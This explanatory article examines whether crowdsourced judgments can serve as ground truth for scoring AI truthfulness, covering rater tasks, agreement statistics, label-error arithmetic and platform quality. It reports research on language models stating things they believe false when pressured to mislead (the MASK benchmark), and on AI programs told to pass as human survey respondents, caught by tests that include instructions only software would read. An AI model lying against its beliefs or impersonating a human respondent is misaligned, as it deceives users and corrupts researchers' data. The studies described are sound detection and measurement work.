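# How reliable are crowdsourced judgments as ground truth for evaluating AI truthfulness

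## How a crowd's judgment becomes the standard an AI is scored against

Researchers and companies collect crowdsourced judgments by paying many online workers to answer small, standardised questions. Machine-learning researchers began buying these judgments in bulk in the 2000s, at first mostly to label photographs. They now also use them to check whether the answers given by language models, the systems behind chatbots, are true. To measure a model's truthfulness, someone must first decide which of its answers are true. That decision becomes the reference label, or ground truth, that researchers score the model against, and it may come from a worker paid a few cents per task. If the label is wrong, the model loses a point for a true answer or gains one for a false answer, and the error isn't visible in the final percentage.

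### From a rater's answer to a model's score

In *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020) collected human judgments of news summaries written by language models. They recruited raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each rater saw an entire article, with its summary shown one sentence at a time, and decided whether each sentence was factually consistent with the article. The researchers told raters to reject ungrammatical sentences and accept sentences that merely copied the article. Three raters judged each summary, for a dollar apiece. The researchers then took the majority answer for each sentence and averaged those answers across the summary.

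Suppose three raters judge a four-sentence summary. All three accept the first two sentences, two accept the third, and only one accepts the fourth. The summary scores 0.75 because a majority accepted three of its four sentences. The score doesn't show that the raters disagreed about the third and fourth.

Wang and colleagues used these scores to grade automatic metrics, so in effect the crowd decided which metric looked good. On one set of articles, their own metric correlated with the raters' scores at 0.55, compared with 0.18 for ROUGE-2, a standard count of overlapping word pairs.

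To score a model, researchers average the crowd's judgments again. In *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2021), MTurk raters judged one random sentence per summary, and the factuality score was the mean of their merged yes-or-no answers over a set of summaries. To limit the reading, the researchers showed raters only the nine source sentences that software had picked as closest in meaning. Even a careful rater would think a fact was unsupported if its only support was elsewhere in the article.

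Other tests compare the model's answers with the crowd's item by item. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of harmful election posts, used the majority vote of three crowd workers as the ground truth and scored language models on how well they reproduced it. This method counts a model as wrong whenever it disagrees with the majority, even if the majority is mistaken.

### Three kinds of rating task

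Checking a claim against a supplied source tests faithfulness, meaning whether the source supports the text. Raters can do this using only what is on the screen, so researchers give the work to people with no special knowledge, but the results show less about truth than one might expect. The instructions in *Transductive Learning for Abstractive News Summarization* (2021) had MTurk raters reject a summary sentence if it contradicted the article or added a fact the article never mentions, so even a true addition would fail. Wang and colleagues had this problem with XSum, a dataset that uses the opening sentence of each news article as the summary and the remainder as the source. The summaries often had details, such as first names, that the remainder lacked. Raters struggled to tell when the model had made a real error, and the team had to put the opening sentence back into the article. A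 faithful summary can also pass while repeating a mistake in the article itself.

The task is also difficult. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019) reports that the researchers tried to buy such labels from crowdsourcing platforms, but agreement and general quality were too low to rely on, so they labelled all 1,434 development and test examples themselves.

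Raters need evidence to check whether a claim is factual. *CAAFC* (2026), which presents an automated fact-checker, used a controlled version of this task with three postgraduate volunteers rather than a crowd. They compared pieces of evidence, picked the one they preferred, and ruled the claim true or false from that evidence alone. Even in this small group, annotators sometimes gave a verdict that contradicted the evidence they had picked. A label made this way can't be more reliable than the evidence behind it, which may be out of date. When raters search for evidence themselves, their search habits and prior beliefs also affect the label.

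The remaining task is to choose the better of two answers. Developers use records of these choices, called preference data, to train a reward model, which predicts the answer that raters would choose. They then train the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. A choice only ranks the two answers, which may both be false. What the ranking measures depends on how the question is worded. *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2021) had MTurk workers pick the most and the least factually consistent summary from a set, and found this method largely reliable. Those workers were comparing summaries against a source. If raters are simply asked which answer is better, their choice also depends on length, tone and what they like to hear, and the recorded vote does not show which factor decided it.

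### Why a rater cannot see honesty in an answer

Factuality is whether a model's statement matches the truth, while honesty is whether the statement matches what the model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from the model's belief with the intent that someone accept it as true. It uses "accuracy" only for whether the model's belief matches the truth.

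One benchmark includes a proposition about the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4 per cent. Suppose a model drafting a press release puts the rate below 5 per cent. A rater with the official figures can mark that statement false, but cannot tell whether the model had the wrong figure or had the right one and wrote something else, because the output is the same either way. *Representation Engineering* (2023) divides untruthful output into these two categories, capability failures and dishonesty. The grading instructions in *Did you lie?* (2026), a study of lie detectors for language models, count even a true statement as a lie if the model believed it was false when making it.

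A test of honesty has to measure the model's belief (B) separately. Ren and colleagues asked the model about each proposition three times in neutral terms, added two indirect questions for yes-or-no propositions, and recorded "no belief" when the replies were inconsistent. They then compared the consistent answers with what the same model wrote under pressure to mislead. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). If a benchmark only compares statements with the truth, readers can easily mistake the rise in accuracy for a rise in honesty.

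Ren and colleagues use a consistent reply to a neutral question as a working definition of a model's belief, though that definition is open to dispute. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is stricter, calling honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses to be true. On either view, a crowd can help establish the ground truth (T) and can compare two replies if it sees both, but it cannot determine the model's belief (B) from a single answer.

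### Who the raters are

The labels in these studies came from different groups of people, and a finding about one group may not hold for another. Open marketplaces such as MTurk let workers register and choose their own tasks. Research panels such as Prolific maintain a pool of vetted participants for researchers to select from. Contractor firms such as Appen and Telus recruit and manage people for a client's labelling project. Some developers run this in-house. *The State of Pilot Study Reporting in Crowdsourcing* (2023) mentions Google researchers who tested tasks on contracted operators through the company's own platform.

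Recruited experts cost more and are not always reliable. *Generating (Factual?) Narrative Summaries of RCTs* (2020), a paper on summarising medical trials, compared several candidates' ratings with a reference set. Only one candidate proved reliable, and even that annotator's chance-corrected agreement with the reference on factuality was a moderate 0.535, where 1 is perfect.

In published research, "the crowd" has mostly meant workers on MTurk. Amazon first built MTurk for internal use, to divide simple tasks that were hard to automate among many people. IEEE Spectrum credits Jeff Bezos with the decision to sell it as a service, which launched in 2005. Amazon marketed it as "artificial artificial intelligence". ACM Queue explained that a program could call the service as it would any remote computer, by sending a request and receiving a result. By 2018 more than 100,000 workers were available,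 but only about 2,000 were working at any one time.

Researchers quickly adopted crowdsourcing. *Beyond Fair Pay* (2021) found that 703 of 6,776 papers at three leading language-technology conferences between 2015 and 2020 used crowdworkers. *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (Hawkins and Mittelstadt, 2023) examined papers from two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, from 2018 onwards. Of the papers that used crowdsourcing, more than half at NeurIPS and 65 per cent at ICLR named Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk). Most of the rest named no platform, and Prolific, the only other platform named in more than one paper, had four mentions.

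Amazon Mechanical Turk stopped taking new customers on 30 July 2026 and closed permanently on 30 September. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026), its workers also became unavailable that day through SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, two Amazon services for labelling and human review. In These Times' *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race*, by Krista Pawloski, who worked on the site from 2008, describes a long decline in which Outlier, Appen, Mercor, Telus and Prolific took more of the market.

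People will go on scoring models against the old labels, but the means of producing those labels again is gone. Artstein (2012), in *Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation*, calls reliability a property of a process, and for much of this literature the process included a labour pool that no longer exists. Anyone who repeats an MTurk study on Prolific changes the raters as well as the date, so a different result could come from either. Published error rates for MTurk workers may be too high or too low for a modern contractor workforce, and finding out requires measuring that workforce. If a paper doesn't name its platform, readers cannot tell whether the problem applies.

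### Measuring agreement

Researchers rarely have the true answers, so they usually report how often raters agree. Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. Its weakness is that two raters who answer "true" to nearly every item will agree on nearly all of them, whether or not they read the items.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write P_o for the observed agreement and P_e for the agreement one would expect if each rater kept the same overall rate of "true" and "false" but handed the answers out at random. Then

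κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here is an invented case in which two raters check 100 statements from a model that rarely errs:

| | Rater B: true | Rater B: false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: true** | 95 | 2 | 97 |
| **Rater A: false** | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| **Total** | 97 | 3 | 100 |

The raters agree on 96 statements, so P_o is 0.96. The agreement expected by chance is 0.97 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.03, or 0.942. Kappa is 0.018 / 0.058, about 0.31. Both raters would report that the model is 97 per cent truthful, but they agree on only one of the five statements either called false.

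Krippendorff's alpha is based on disagreement instead. It is defined as α = 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. For the table above, alpha is 0.32. It works with any number of raters, with missing answers, and with scales on which some disagreements are worse than others. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, think weighted coefficients of this type may suit many text-labelling tasks better than kappa, but warn that their values are even harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues reported alphas of 0.51 and 0.34 for their two sets of summaries. Every automatic metric also correlated less well with the raters on the second set. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the freer style of those summaries, but noisier labels would also lower the correlations.

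Real data can show the same pattern as the invented table. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) compares how two companies' models fail at commercial recommendations. The two sets of labels matched in 95.1 per cent of cases, but chance alone would have produced 93.0 per cent agreement, so kappa was 0.29.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret such numbers. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), where annotators judged most items correct, reports a kappa of zero on subsets where one annotator never varied. The paper treats this as a distortion and also reports a coefficient that is less sensitive to lopsided data. Kappa is indeed unstable in such cases. If the two raters in the table had each flagged three statements and agreed on two of them instead of one, kappa would have risen from 0.31 to 0.66. But the purpose of evaluating truthfulness is to find the rare false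 statements, and a low kappa is a fair warning that raters are not finding the same ones.

Percentage agreement alone can hide how much annotators would agree by chance. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two annotators agreed on 87.8 per cent of 49 claims, and the researchers considered that enough to let one person label each later claim. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.76 if each annotator had called half the claims supported, but 0.32 if each had called nine in ten supported.

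Even a kappa of 1 would not show that the raters are correct. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* defines reliability as agreement between raters and validity as agreement between a rater and a gold standard. Artstein compares a mercury thermometer that repeats its readings to within 0.1°C with an infrared one that varies by 0.4°C. The mercury thermometer is more reliable, but if its scale were printed two degrees too high, every reading would be wrong, and repeating the readings would not reveal the error. Similarly, raters who grew up with the same misconception can make a shared error, a mistake that many raters make on the same item, which increases their agreement.

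Agreement can rise for other reasons unrelated to truth. *CAAFC* notes that annotators with similar backgrounds tend to agree more than crowd workers do. Discussion also raises agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of models that flatter their users, three annotators settled their labels after discussing them, and the researchers say the resulting figures do not measure independent reliability. Disagreement sometimes comes from the item being labeled. *Empirical methodology for crowdsourcing ground truth* (Dumitrache, Timmermans and Inel, 2021) compared majority voting with measures that track disagreement among crowd workers, on tasks from medical text to news events, and concluded that good labels depend on measuring that disagreement.

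## How much label error a truthfulness score can bear

Wrong reference labels affect a model's score differently depending on the type of task and which items the raters got wrong, so a benchmark's error rate alone is not enough to judge how far to trust its scores. The formulas below describe most of this effect, where *a* is the true accuracy of the system under test and *e* is the share of reference labels that are wrong.

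### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose a model answers factual questions in its own words and earns a point whenever its answer matches the answer key. Where the key is wrong, a correct answer earns nothing, so

measured accuracy ≈ a(1 − e)

If 3 per cent of the answer key is wrong, a perfect model scores 97 per cent, and a model that correctly answers 80 per cent of the questions scores 77.6. These figures leave out cases where a model makes the same mistake as the key and earns a point for it. Such cases are rare when a question has many possible wrong answers, but they matter when scores are near 97 per cent. A model that scores 98 per cent against this key must have repeated the key's mistake on at least one question in a hundred.

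With true-or-false labels, a system that misjudges a statement always matches a wrong label, because there are only two answers to choose from. Take an error detector, a program that marks statements as true or false. If the wrong labels fall without regard to the detector's own mistakes,

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With 15 per cent of labels wrong, a detector that is truly 95 per cent accurate scores 81.5 per cent, and one that is 90 per cent accurate scores 78. The better detector still scores higher, but its lead shrinks from 5 points to 3.5. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) shows that, for any two detectors whose mistakes are unrelated to the label errors, the expected gap is the true gap multiplied by (1 − 2e), where e is the fraction of labels that are wrong.

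Detecting a smaller gap takes more statements, roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many. If these two detectors make their mistakes independently, they disagree on 14 per cent of statements. For an 80 per cent chance of telling them apart at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a researcher needs about 430 statements if the labels are perfect, or about 890 if 15 per cent of the labels are wrong.

Raters may also miss false statements far more often than they reject true ones. Two figures describe this. Sensitivity here is the share of false statements that raters flag, and specificity is the share of true statements that they pass. If *f* is the true share of false statements in a model's output,

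measured false rate = f × sensitivity + (1 − f)(1 − specificity)

If 20 per cent of a model's statements are false, and raters catch half of those but wrongly flag 2 per cent of the true ones, they will report a false rate of 11.6 per cent (0.10 + 0.016), a little over half the actual rate.

The same raters would make a very good model look worse than it is. If only 1 per cent of its statements were false, they would mark about 2.5 per cent as false, and four-fifths of those would actually be true. Missed falsehoods and false alarms cancel out when just under 4 per cent of statements are false. If models improve past that point over the years, evaluations that keep using these raters will understate the early error rates and overstate the later ones.

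### Correcting a score from an audited sample

If someone knows the raters' sensitivity and specificity, they can run the formula backwards:

f = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example this is (0.116 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.50 + 0.98 − 1), or 0.096 / 0.48, which recovers the true 20 per cent. Epidemiologists have used this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers, and the algebra is the same for human raters.

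Sensitivity and specificity are estimated from an audit, in which more reliable people establish the truth for a sample of items. The sample has to include statements that the raters passed, since errors they missed can't be found by auditing only flagged statements. The audit also adds uncertainty. In the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use, the sampling errors in the measured rate, the sensitivity and the specificity are added together, and the total is divided by (sensitivity + specificity − 1)². When sensitivity + specificity − 1 is 0.48, every margin of error roughly doubles.

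Suppose raters label 1,000 statements and experts audit a separate random 200, of which 40 turn out to be false. The 95 per cent margins work out approximately as follows:

| Method | Estimated false rate | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' labels, uncorrected | 11.6% | ±2.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 20% | ±8.5 |
| Audited sample alone | 20% | ±5.5 |
| PPI++ | 20% | ±4.6 |

The uncorrected figure has the narrowest margin and is the only wrong one. The corrected figure is less precise than the audit alone, so with raters this poor the researcher could have done better by discarding the 1,000 crowd labels. The PPI++ method starts from the audited result and uses the raters' labels only to adjust it, but the 1,000 labels still narrow the margin by less than a point.

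Lee and colleagues still prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction, because it stays valid when the audited sample has a different mix of true and false statements from the test. A researcher can therefore weight the audit toward false statements, which are used to estimate sensitivity. They suggest a pilot with about ten true and ten false statements, then using the pilot's error rates to decide how many of each to audit. The correction also seems to allow one audit to serve for many models.

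*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly reusing an audit can go wrong. Reuse is safe only if the raters are equally good at judging every model's answers. Suppose 24 per cent of a second model's statements are false, but it writes so persuasively that raters catch only 30 per cent of them. Its measured rate of false statements is 8.7 per cent, compared with 11.6 for the first model. Correcting both rates with the first model's audit gives 14 per cent for the second model and 20 for the first. The correction doubles the second model's apparent lead from about 3 points to 6, when that model is actually 4 points worse.

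Fiedler found such a reversal in real data, with a language model as the judge. On the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark, the judge's sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Correcting both models' scores from one audited sample gave a confident result in favour of the worse model. Fiedler advises reporting this quantity separately for each model, with its uncertainty, and distrusting a shared correction when the values differ. Checking that requires audited answers from every model, which removes much of the saving.

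### When label errors reverse a ranking

Random label errors shrink the gap between two detectors' scores, but they don't change which one is expected to score higher. Errors that raters share can change the ranking if one detector makes them too. Suppose the detectors that are truly 95 and 90 per cent accurate are again scored on 1,000 statements with 150 wrong labels, but this time the wrong labels come from a habit the raters share, such as accepting any claim that includes a precise figure.

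The better detector classifies all 150 mislabelled statements correctly and makes its 50 mistakes elsewhere, so it matches the labels on 800 statements and scores 80 per cent. The worse detector has learned to make the same errors as the raters. All 100 of its mistakes are on mislabelled statements, where they match the wrong label and count as correct, so it matches the labels on 950 statements and scores 95 per cent. The true accuracies and the label error rate are the same as before, but the worse detector now leads by 15 points.

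An error rate much lower than 15 per cent is enough to do this. The two detectors disagree on only 150 statements, so only those affect the comparison. The better detector is right on 100 of them and the worse one on 50. Each wrong label among the 100 takes a point from the better detector and gives one to the other, so 25 wrong labels, an overall error rate of 2.5 per cent, are enough for a tie. Dorner and Hardt state that, in general, the order can reverse only if labels are less accurate where the better detector is right than where the worse one is. They mention that this could happen if a detector were trained on part of the test set. Training a detector on labels from the same pool of raters could plausibly have the same effect.

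The best-known evidence that models pick up labelling mistakes comes from photographs. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. Software flagged labels that conflicted with a model's predictions, and five MTurk workers reviewed each flagged item that the team checked. The team counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers supported it. About half of the flagged labels failed this test, for an average error rate of at least 3.3 per cent. The rate was about 6 per cent for ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, but the estimate rose to nearly 20 per cent when experts also reviewed images that the software had not flagged.

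Correcting the ImageNet labels left the overall ranking of 34 image classifiers largely unchanged, but it roughly reversed their ranking on the mislabelled images alone. NASNet, a large model, fell from first to 29th on those images, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Part of this reversal is arithmetic, since a classifier that matches a wrong label can't also match the right one. The software that flagged the images also used a close relative of ResNet-18, which may have favoured that family. But the large models reproduced the mistakes more often than the small ones did, even though they had never seen these test labels. The most likely explanation is that they had learned a pattern of error from similar labels in training.

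### More items or more raters

The money for a second label on one statement could pay for a first label on another. For ranking two detectors, Dorner and Hardt prove that labelling new statements is better once the budget is large enough, and a numerical search over nearly five billion settings found no exception at smaller budgets. If each rater is right 75 per cent of the time, a majority vote of three independent raters is right about 84 per cent of the time, which makes the expected gap between the detectors' measured scores 1.4 times as large. Spending the same money on three times as many statements cuts the random error in that gap by a factor of 1.7. A three-way vote never increases the expected gap by more than a factor of 1.5, at any level of rater accuracy.

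They allow exceptions for studies that need a precise accuracy rather than a ranking, for items that are expensive to obtain, and for label errors that favour the worse detector. Many truthfulness tests meet at least one of these conditions, because developers quote error rates as absolute figures and a good factual question may cost more to write than to label. The proof also assumes that raters are more likely to be right than wrong on every item, which is false for popular misconceptions.

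Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, studied the same choice by simulation. They fitted a simulator to five sets of human labels, covering toxic comments, chatbot safety, offensive language and tweets about jobs. They then simulated two models, one that answered as the raters would and one with added random noise. They varied the number of items and the number of raters per item, from 1 to 500, to find the fewest total ratings with which a significance test could distinguish the two models.

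The answer depended on the scoring method. For accuracy against the most common answer, one or two raters per item worked best on four of the five datasets, and the exception had twelve possible answers. For comparisons of the whole spread of answers, 1,000 ratings or fewer in total were enough on every dataset, and 40 to 240 raters per item gave the best results. On the toxicity data, that means about eight comments, each rated by 120 people. Eight comments may be enough to separate two simulated models whose flaws are the same on every comment, but hardly anyone would accept them as a test of toxicity.

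Korn and Welty (2026) summarise this work in *Building better AI benchmarks*, advising that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that more than ten may be necessary. This advice applies to measuring a range of opinion. For statements that are simply true or false, their finding on accuracy favours more items over more raters. None of the five datasets was about truthfulness, and the team did not test its recommendations on newly collected labels.

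The simulator also drew new answers for every item, whereas a real rater labels many items and brings the same habits to each. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) adds those habits to the simulation. With this change, the best number of raters per item for one of the scoring methods rose from 40 to 100 on the chatbot-safety data.

Whether extra labels help depends on where the errors come from. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats each label as the truth plus errors from the difficulty of the item, the rater's stable tendencies, and momentary lapses. In one of its examples, a rater without medical knowledge rejects a true claim about vitamin D every time it comes up. In another, a rater knows that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, but gets it wrong once because of tiredness. Lapses average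 out over more items, but a rater's tendencies average out only if the work is spread over more raters. If an item is difficult enough to mislead nearly everyone, more labels won't correct the error.

Chew and colleagues tested the framework on 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators judged whether one sentence in each pair followed from the other, then reviewed the pooled answers two months later. When the researchers took the annotators' consensus as the truth, differences between items accounted for more of the error than differences between annotators or between rounds. The odds of a wrong label were about nine times higher on ambiguous items, but that figure is partly circular because the researchers identified ambiguous items from the annotators' own answers. This method also misses any mistake that all four annotators made. When the researchers instead counted an answer as wrong only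 if the annotator who gave it later rejected it, differences between annotators were large and differences between items almost vanished. They conclude that disagreement on this task comes mainly from stable differences between annotators, not from hard items alone. The study had only four annotators and one task, so the proportions may not hold for fact-checking by a crowd.

### Setting the tolerance before buying labels

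A researcher can decide how much label error is acceptable before paying for any labels, based on the claim the study is meant to support. If the claim is an absolute figure, such as a model's false rate, the researcher should put the lowest and highest plausible true rates through the sensitivity and specificity formula. If either result differs from the assumed true rate by more than is acceptable, the researcher needs to budget for an audit.

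If the claim is that one system beats another, the starting point is the smallest true gap that would matter, *g*. The lead survives any pattern of label errors as long as

e < g/2

because each wrong label can move the gap by at most two items. For a 5-point gap, the limit is 2.5 per cent.

If there is good reason to think that the errors are unrelated to either system's mistakes, the budget sets the limit instead. Let N₀ be the number of items the comparison would need with perfect labels, and N the number the researcher can afford. Then

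e ≤ ½(1 − √(N₀/N))

For the two detectors above, N₀ is about 430, so a study with 1,000 statements can tolerate a label error rate of about 17 per cent. A study with too few statements for its error rate will probably find no clear difference. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) warns against taking such a result as evidence that two models are equally good. It finds that many comparisons based on human preferences are too small to detect the differences being studied, and recommends justifying the sample size with a pilot or a power calculation.

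A pilot with two raters per item gives a first estimate of the error rate *e*. If the raters' errors are independent and half the statements are true, kappa equals (1 − 2e)², so an error rate of 15 per cent corresponds to a kappa of 0.49. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) also uses agreement as a rough guide to how misleading a score against a few raters will be. Shared errors raise kappa, so a high value doesn't show that the labels are accurate enough, though a low value can be reason to reject a plan.

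If a pilot estimates the label error rate at between 2.5 and 17 per cent, we can't tell which detector is more accurate until someone checks which statements are mislabelled. The cheapest way to check is to run both detectors first, then have experts audit a sample of the statements on which the detectors disagree.

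## Choosing a platform and screening out careless and automated respondents

Wrong labels can come from raters who misjudge a statement, raters who never read it, or software that answers for them. Careful recruitment and a few test questions can keep out many of the careless raters and automated respondents before they label anything. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from psychology and polling. Researchers there recruit on the same platforms as AI researchers but ask about opinions and personality, so their failure rates are only a rough guide for fact-checking work.

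### What careless raters do to the labels

Inattentive responding means answering with less effort than the question needs. Some raters click at random. Others pick the same option every time, which survey researchers call straightlining, or do as little as they can, such as judging a summary without reading the article. People also lie about themselves to get into a task. *Data quality in online human-subjects research* (Douglas, Ewell and Brauer, 2023) cites an earlier study in which more than half of the participants falsely reported being colour-blind. A task that asks for nurses to check medical answers gives people the same reason to lie, and those who do may be careful enough to pass every attention check.

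Suppose 20 per cent of raters guess on yes-or-no items and the rest are 90 per cent accurate. The accuracy of the whole pool is

0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82

so the guessers raise the error rate from 10 to 18 per cent. If a fifth of the model's statements are really false, this pool will report that 31 per cent are.

If the careless fifth instead answer "true" every time, the pool is 88 per cent accurate and labels 21 per cent of statements false, which is almost the correct share. But it catches only 72 per cent of the false statements, compared with 90 per cent for the attentive raters alone. The share is nearly correct only because false alarms happen to offset the missed falsehoods. The careless raters also share their errors, because they all miss the same statements.

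Some people answer yes to nearly everything. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, surveyed 11,114 US adults for the Pew Research Center in November 2024. Ten per cent claimed to have visited the International Space Station, and 7 per cent said yes to at least ten of 15 yes-or-no questions. Pew used a similar measure in 2023 and found such frequent yes answers among 8 per cent of people who had signed up for surveys online, but only 1 to 2 per cent of people in panels recruited by random sampling.

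### Comparing the platforms

For *Data quality of platforms and panels for online behavioral research*, Peer and colleagues (2021) asked behavioural researchers what mattered most in their data, and settled on attention, comprehension, honesty and reliability. They then ran two studies with about 4,000 participants from MTurk, Prolific, CloudResearch (whose services include screening MTurk workers) and two commercial panels, Qualtrics and Dynata. They tested the platforms with and without filters based on approval ratings, which record how often buyers accepted a worker's past tasks. According to Prolific's summary, the platforms differed most in comprehension, attention and honesty. An erratum later corrected some of the honesty results, but in the corrected results, MTurk workers were still more likely to behave dishonestly than those on Prolific or CloudResearch.

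*Reply to MTurk, Prolific or panels?* (2021) disputed the comparison and pointed out that most of the researchers behind it worked for Prolific. Douglas and colleagues report that these researchers first ran the comparison with many of CloudResearch's quality filters off, then added a second study with the filters on after CloudResearch objected.

Douglas and colleagues had no ties to or funding from any platform. They gave the same survey, estimated to take eight minutes, to about 500 people from each of four paid sources and to 555 psychology students. Participants from MTurk, CloudResearch and Prolific were each paid $0.96 and had completed at least 100 earlier surveys with an approval rating of 95 per cent or more.

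| | MTurk | MTurk through CloudResearch | Prolific | Qualtrics | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose "strongly agree" when told to | 94% | 97% | 98% | 93% | 89% |
| Recognised the video they had watched | 52% | 82% | 83% | 75% | 73% |
| Took over three minutes | 83% | 89% | 90% | 79% | 82% |
| Called their own data high-quality | 54% | 80% | 86% | 85% | 77% |
| Met the full quality standard | 26% | 62% | 68% | 53% | 53% |
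| Cost per person who met it | $4.36 | $2.00 | $1.90 | $8.17 | no payment |

To meet the full standard, respondents had to pass at least four of five attention checks, take at least three minutes, leave either a sensible comment or none, and rate their own data as high-quality. They also could not share a worker ID, internet address or location with anyone else in the sample. This standard is strict, and nearly half of the MTurk sample failed on location alone. A shared location may mean that one person has several accounts, but it could also mean that two honest people are in the same building.

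The CloudResearch respondents were also MTurk workers on the same pay, but CloudResearch had filtered them with a list of approved workers and blocks on duplicate internet addresses and suspicious locations. People chose their own platforms, so this wasn't a randomised test, but the rise in the share of usable respondents from 26 to 62 per cent within one marketplace is hard to explain without the filters. Screening also saved money, because the unfiltered MTurk sample had the lowest total cost of the paid sources but cost more than twice as much per usable respondent as the CloudResearch sample.

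### How many respondents are automated

An automated respondent is software that completes a task with no person answering. In 2026 Andrew Gordon, a researcher at Prolific, and his colleagues tried to count automated respondents in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. They recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and used some platforms in more than one way, which gave 13 conditions.

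Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reported that a study flagged fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 providers, and about 16 per cent of 400 responses from MTurk. The study's abstract gives a range of 11 to 16 per cent for MTurk. The flagged responses were poor and looked like they came from old-fashioned scripted bots. When the researchers ran three chatbots through the survey, the chatbots scored better than the human respondents on nearly every measure of quality, so screening only for good answers would have kept the chatbots in the sample.

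Differences between groups of people mattered several times more than automation did. Panels that recruit their own members (direct panels) did better on nearly every measure than marketplaces that resell respondents from many suppliers. In *The AI agent debate in online research*, Bradley (2026) uses a quality threshold of 90 per cent and puts the cost per good respondent at $8.26 on direct panels and $74.43 on marketplaces. Bradley is the chief executive of Prolific, a direct panel.

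Prolific also funded the study, employed two of its authors and built its detector. In the company's pilot, the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by five AI programs and passed all 124 completed by people. With samples of that size, it could still miss about 2 per cent of surveys completed by such programs. Its performance against programs that Prolific didn't test is more uncertain. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College who declined to collaborate on the study, told Retraction Watch that its claims cannot be verified, because Prolific hasn't given outside researchers access to the detector.

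Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, ran an experiment that outsiders can inspect. They put 12 detection tests into one survey, then gave it to 211 people in person and to commercial AI programs told to pass as human. They kept five tests, each of which more than 40 per cent of the programs but fewer than 2 per cent of the people failed. One measures typing patterns, one asks questions that a person is unlikely to be able to answer, two contain instructions that only software would read, and one is Google's reCAPTCHA. Every commercial program failed at least one of the five. Some of the discarded tests had failure rates above 16 per cent among the people, and without the in-person group the researchers might have mistaken those failures for signs of automation.

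| Source | Respondents | Failed typing test | Failed any of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| MTurk, unfiltered | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% |

Prolific's rate did not differ significantly from the in-person rate. The samples are small, so the order in the middle of the table could easily change, but MTurk would still rank last.

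These rates are much higher than those Gordon's team found, mainly because the two studies counted different things. The Prolific detector checks for an automated environment. The tests Zhang and colleagues used can also flag people who paste in text or look up answers, which people are more likely to do at home than in front of a research assistant. Treating every flagged response as automated would probably overstate the amount of automation on every platform. The distinction may matter little to a researcher buying labels, since a pasted answer isn't the rater's own judgment either.

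### The dispute over Westwood's automated respondent

Westwood had started the argument with *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), in which he reported that his automated respondent passed 99.8 per cent of attention checks. The paper won a prize from PNAS, the journal that published it (Dartmouth, *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study*, 2026).

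In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that Westwood's program only completed a survey that someone had handed to it. To corrupt real data, they argue, a program would also have to open an account, build up a believable history and avoid a platform's checks over many surveys. That is harder than finishing a survey, and nobody had shown a program doing it. They also accuse Westwood of failing to distinguish clearly between automated respondents and people who get help from a chatbot.

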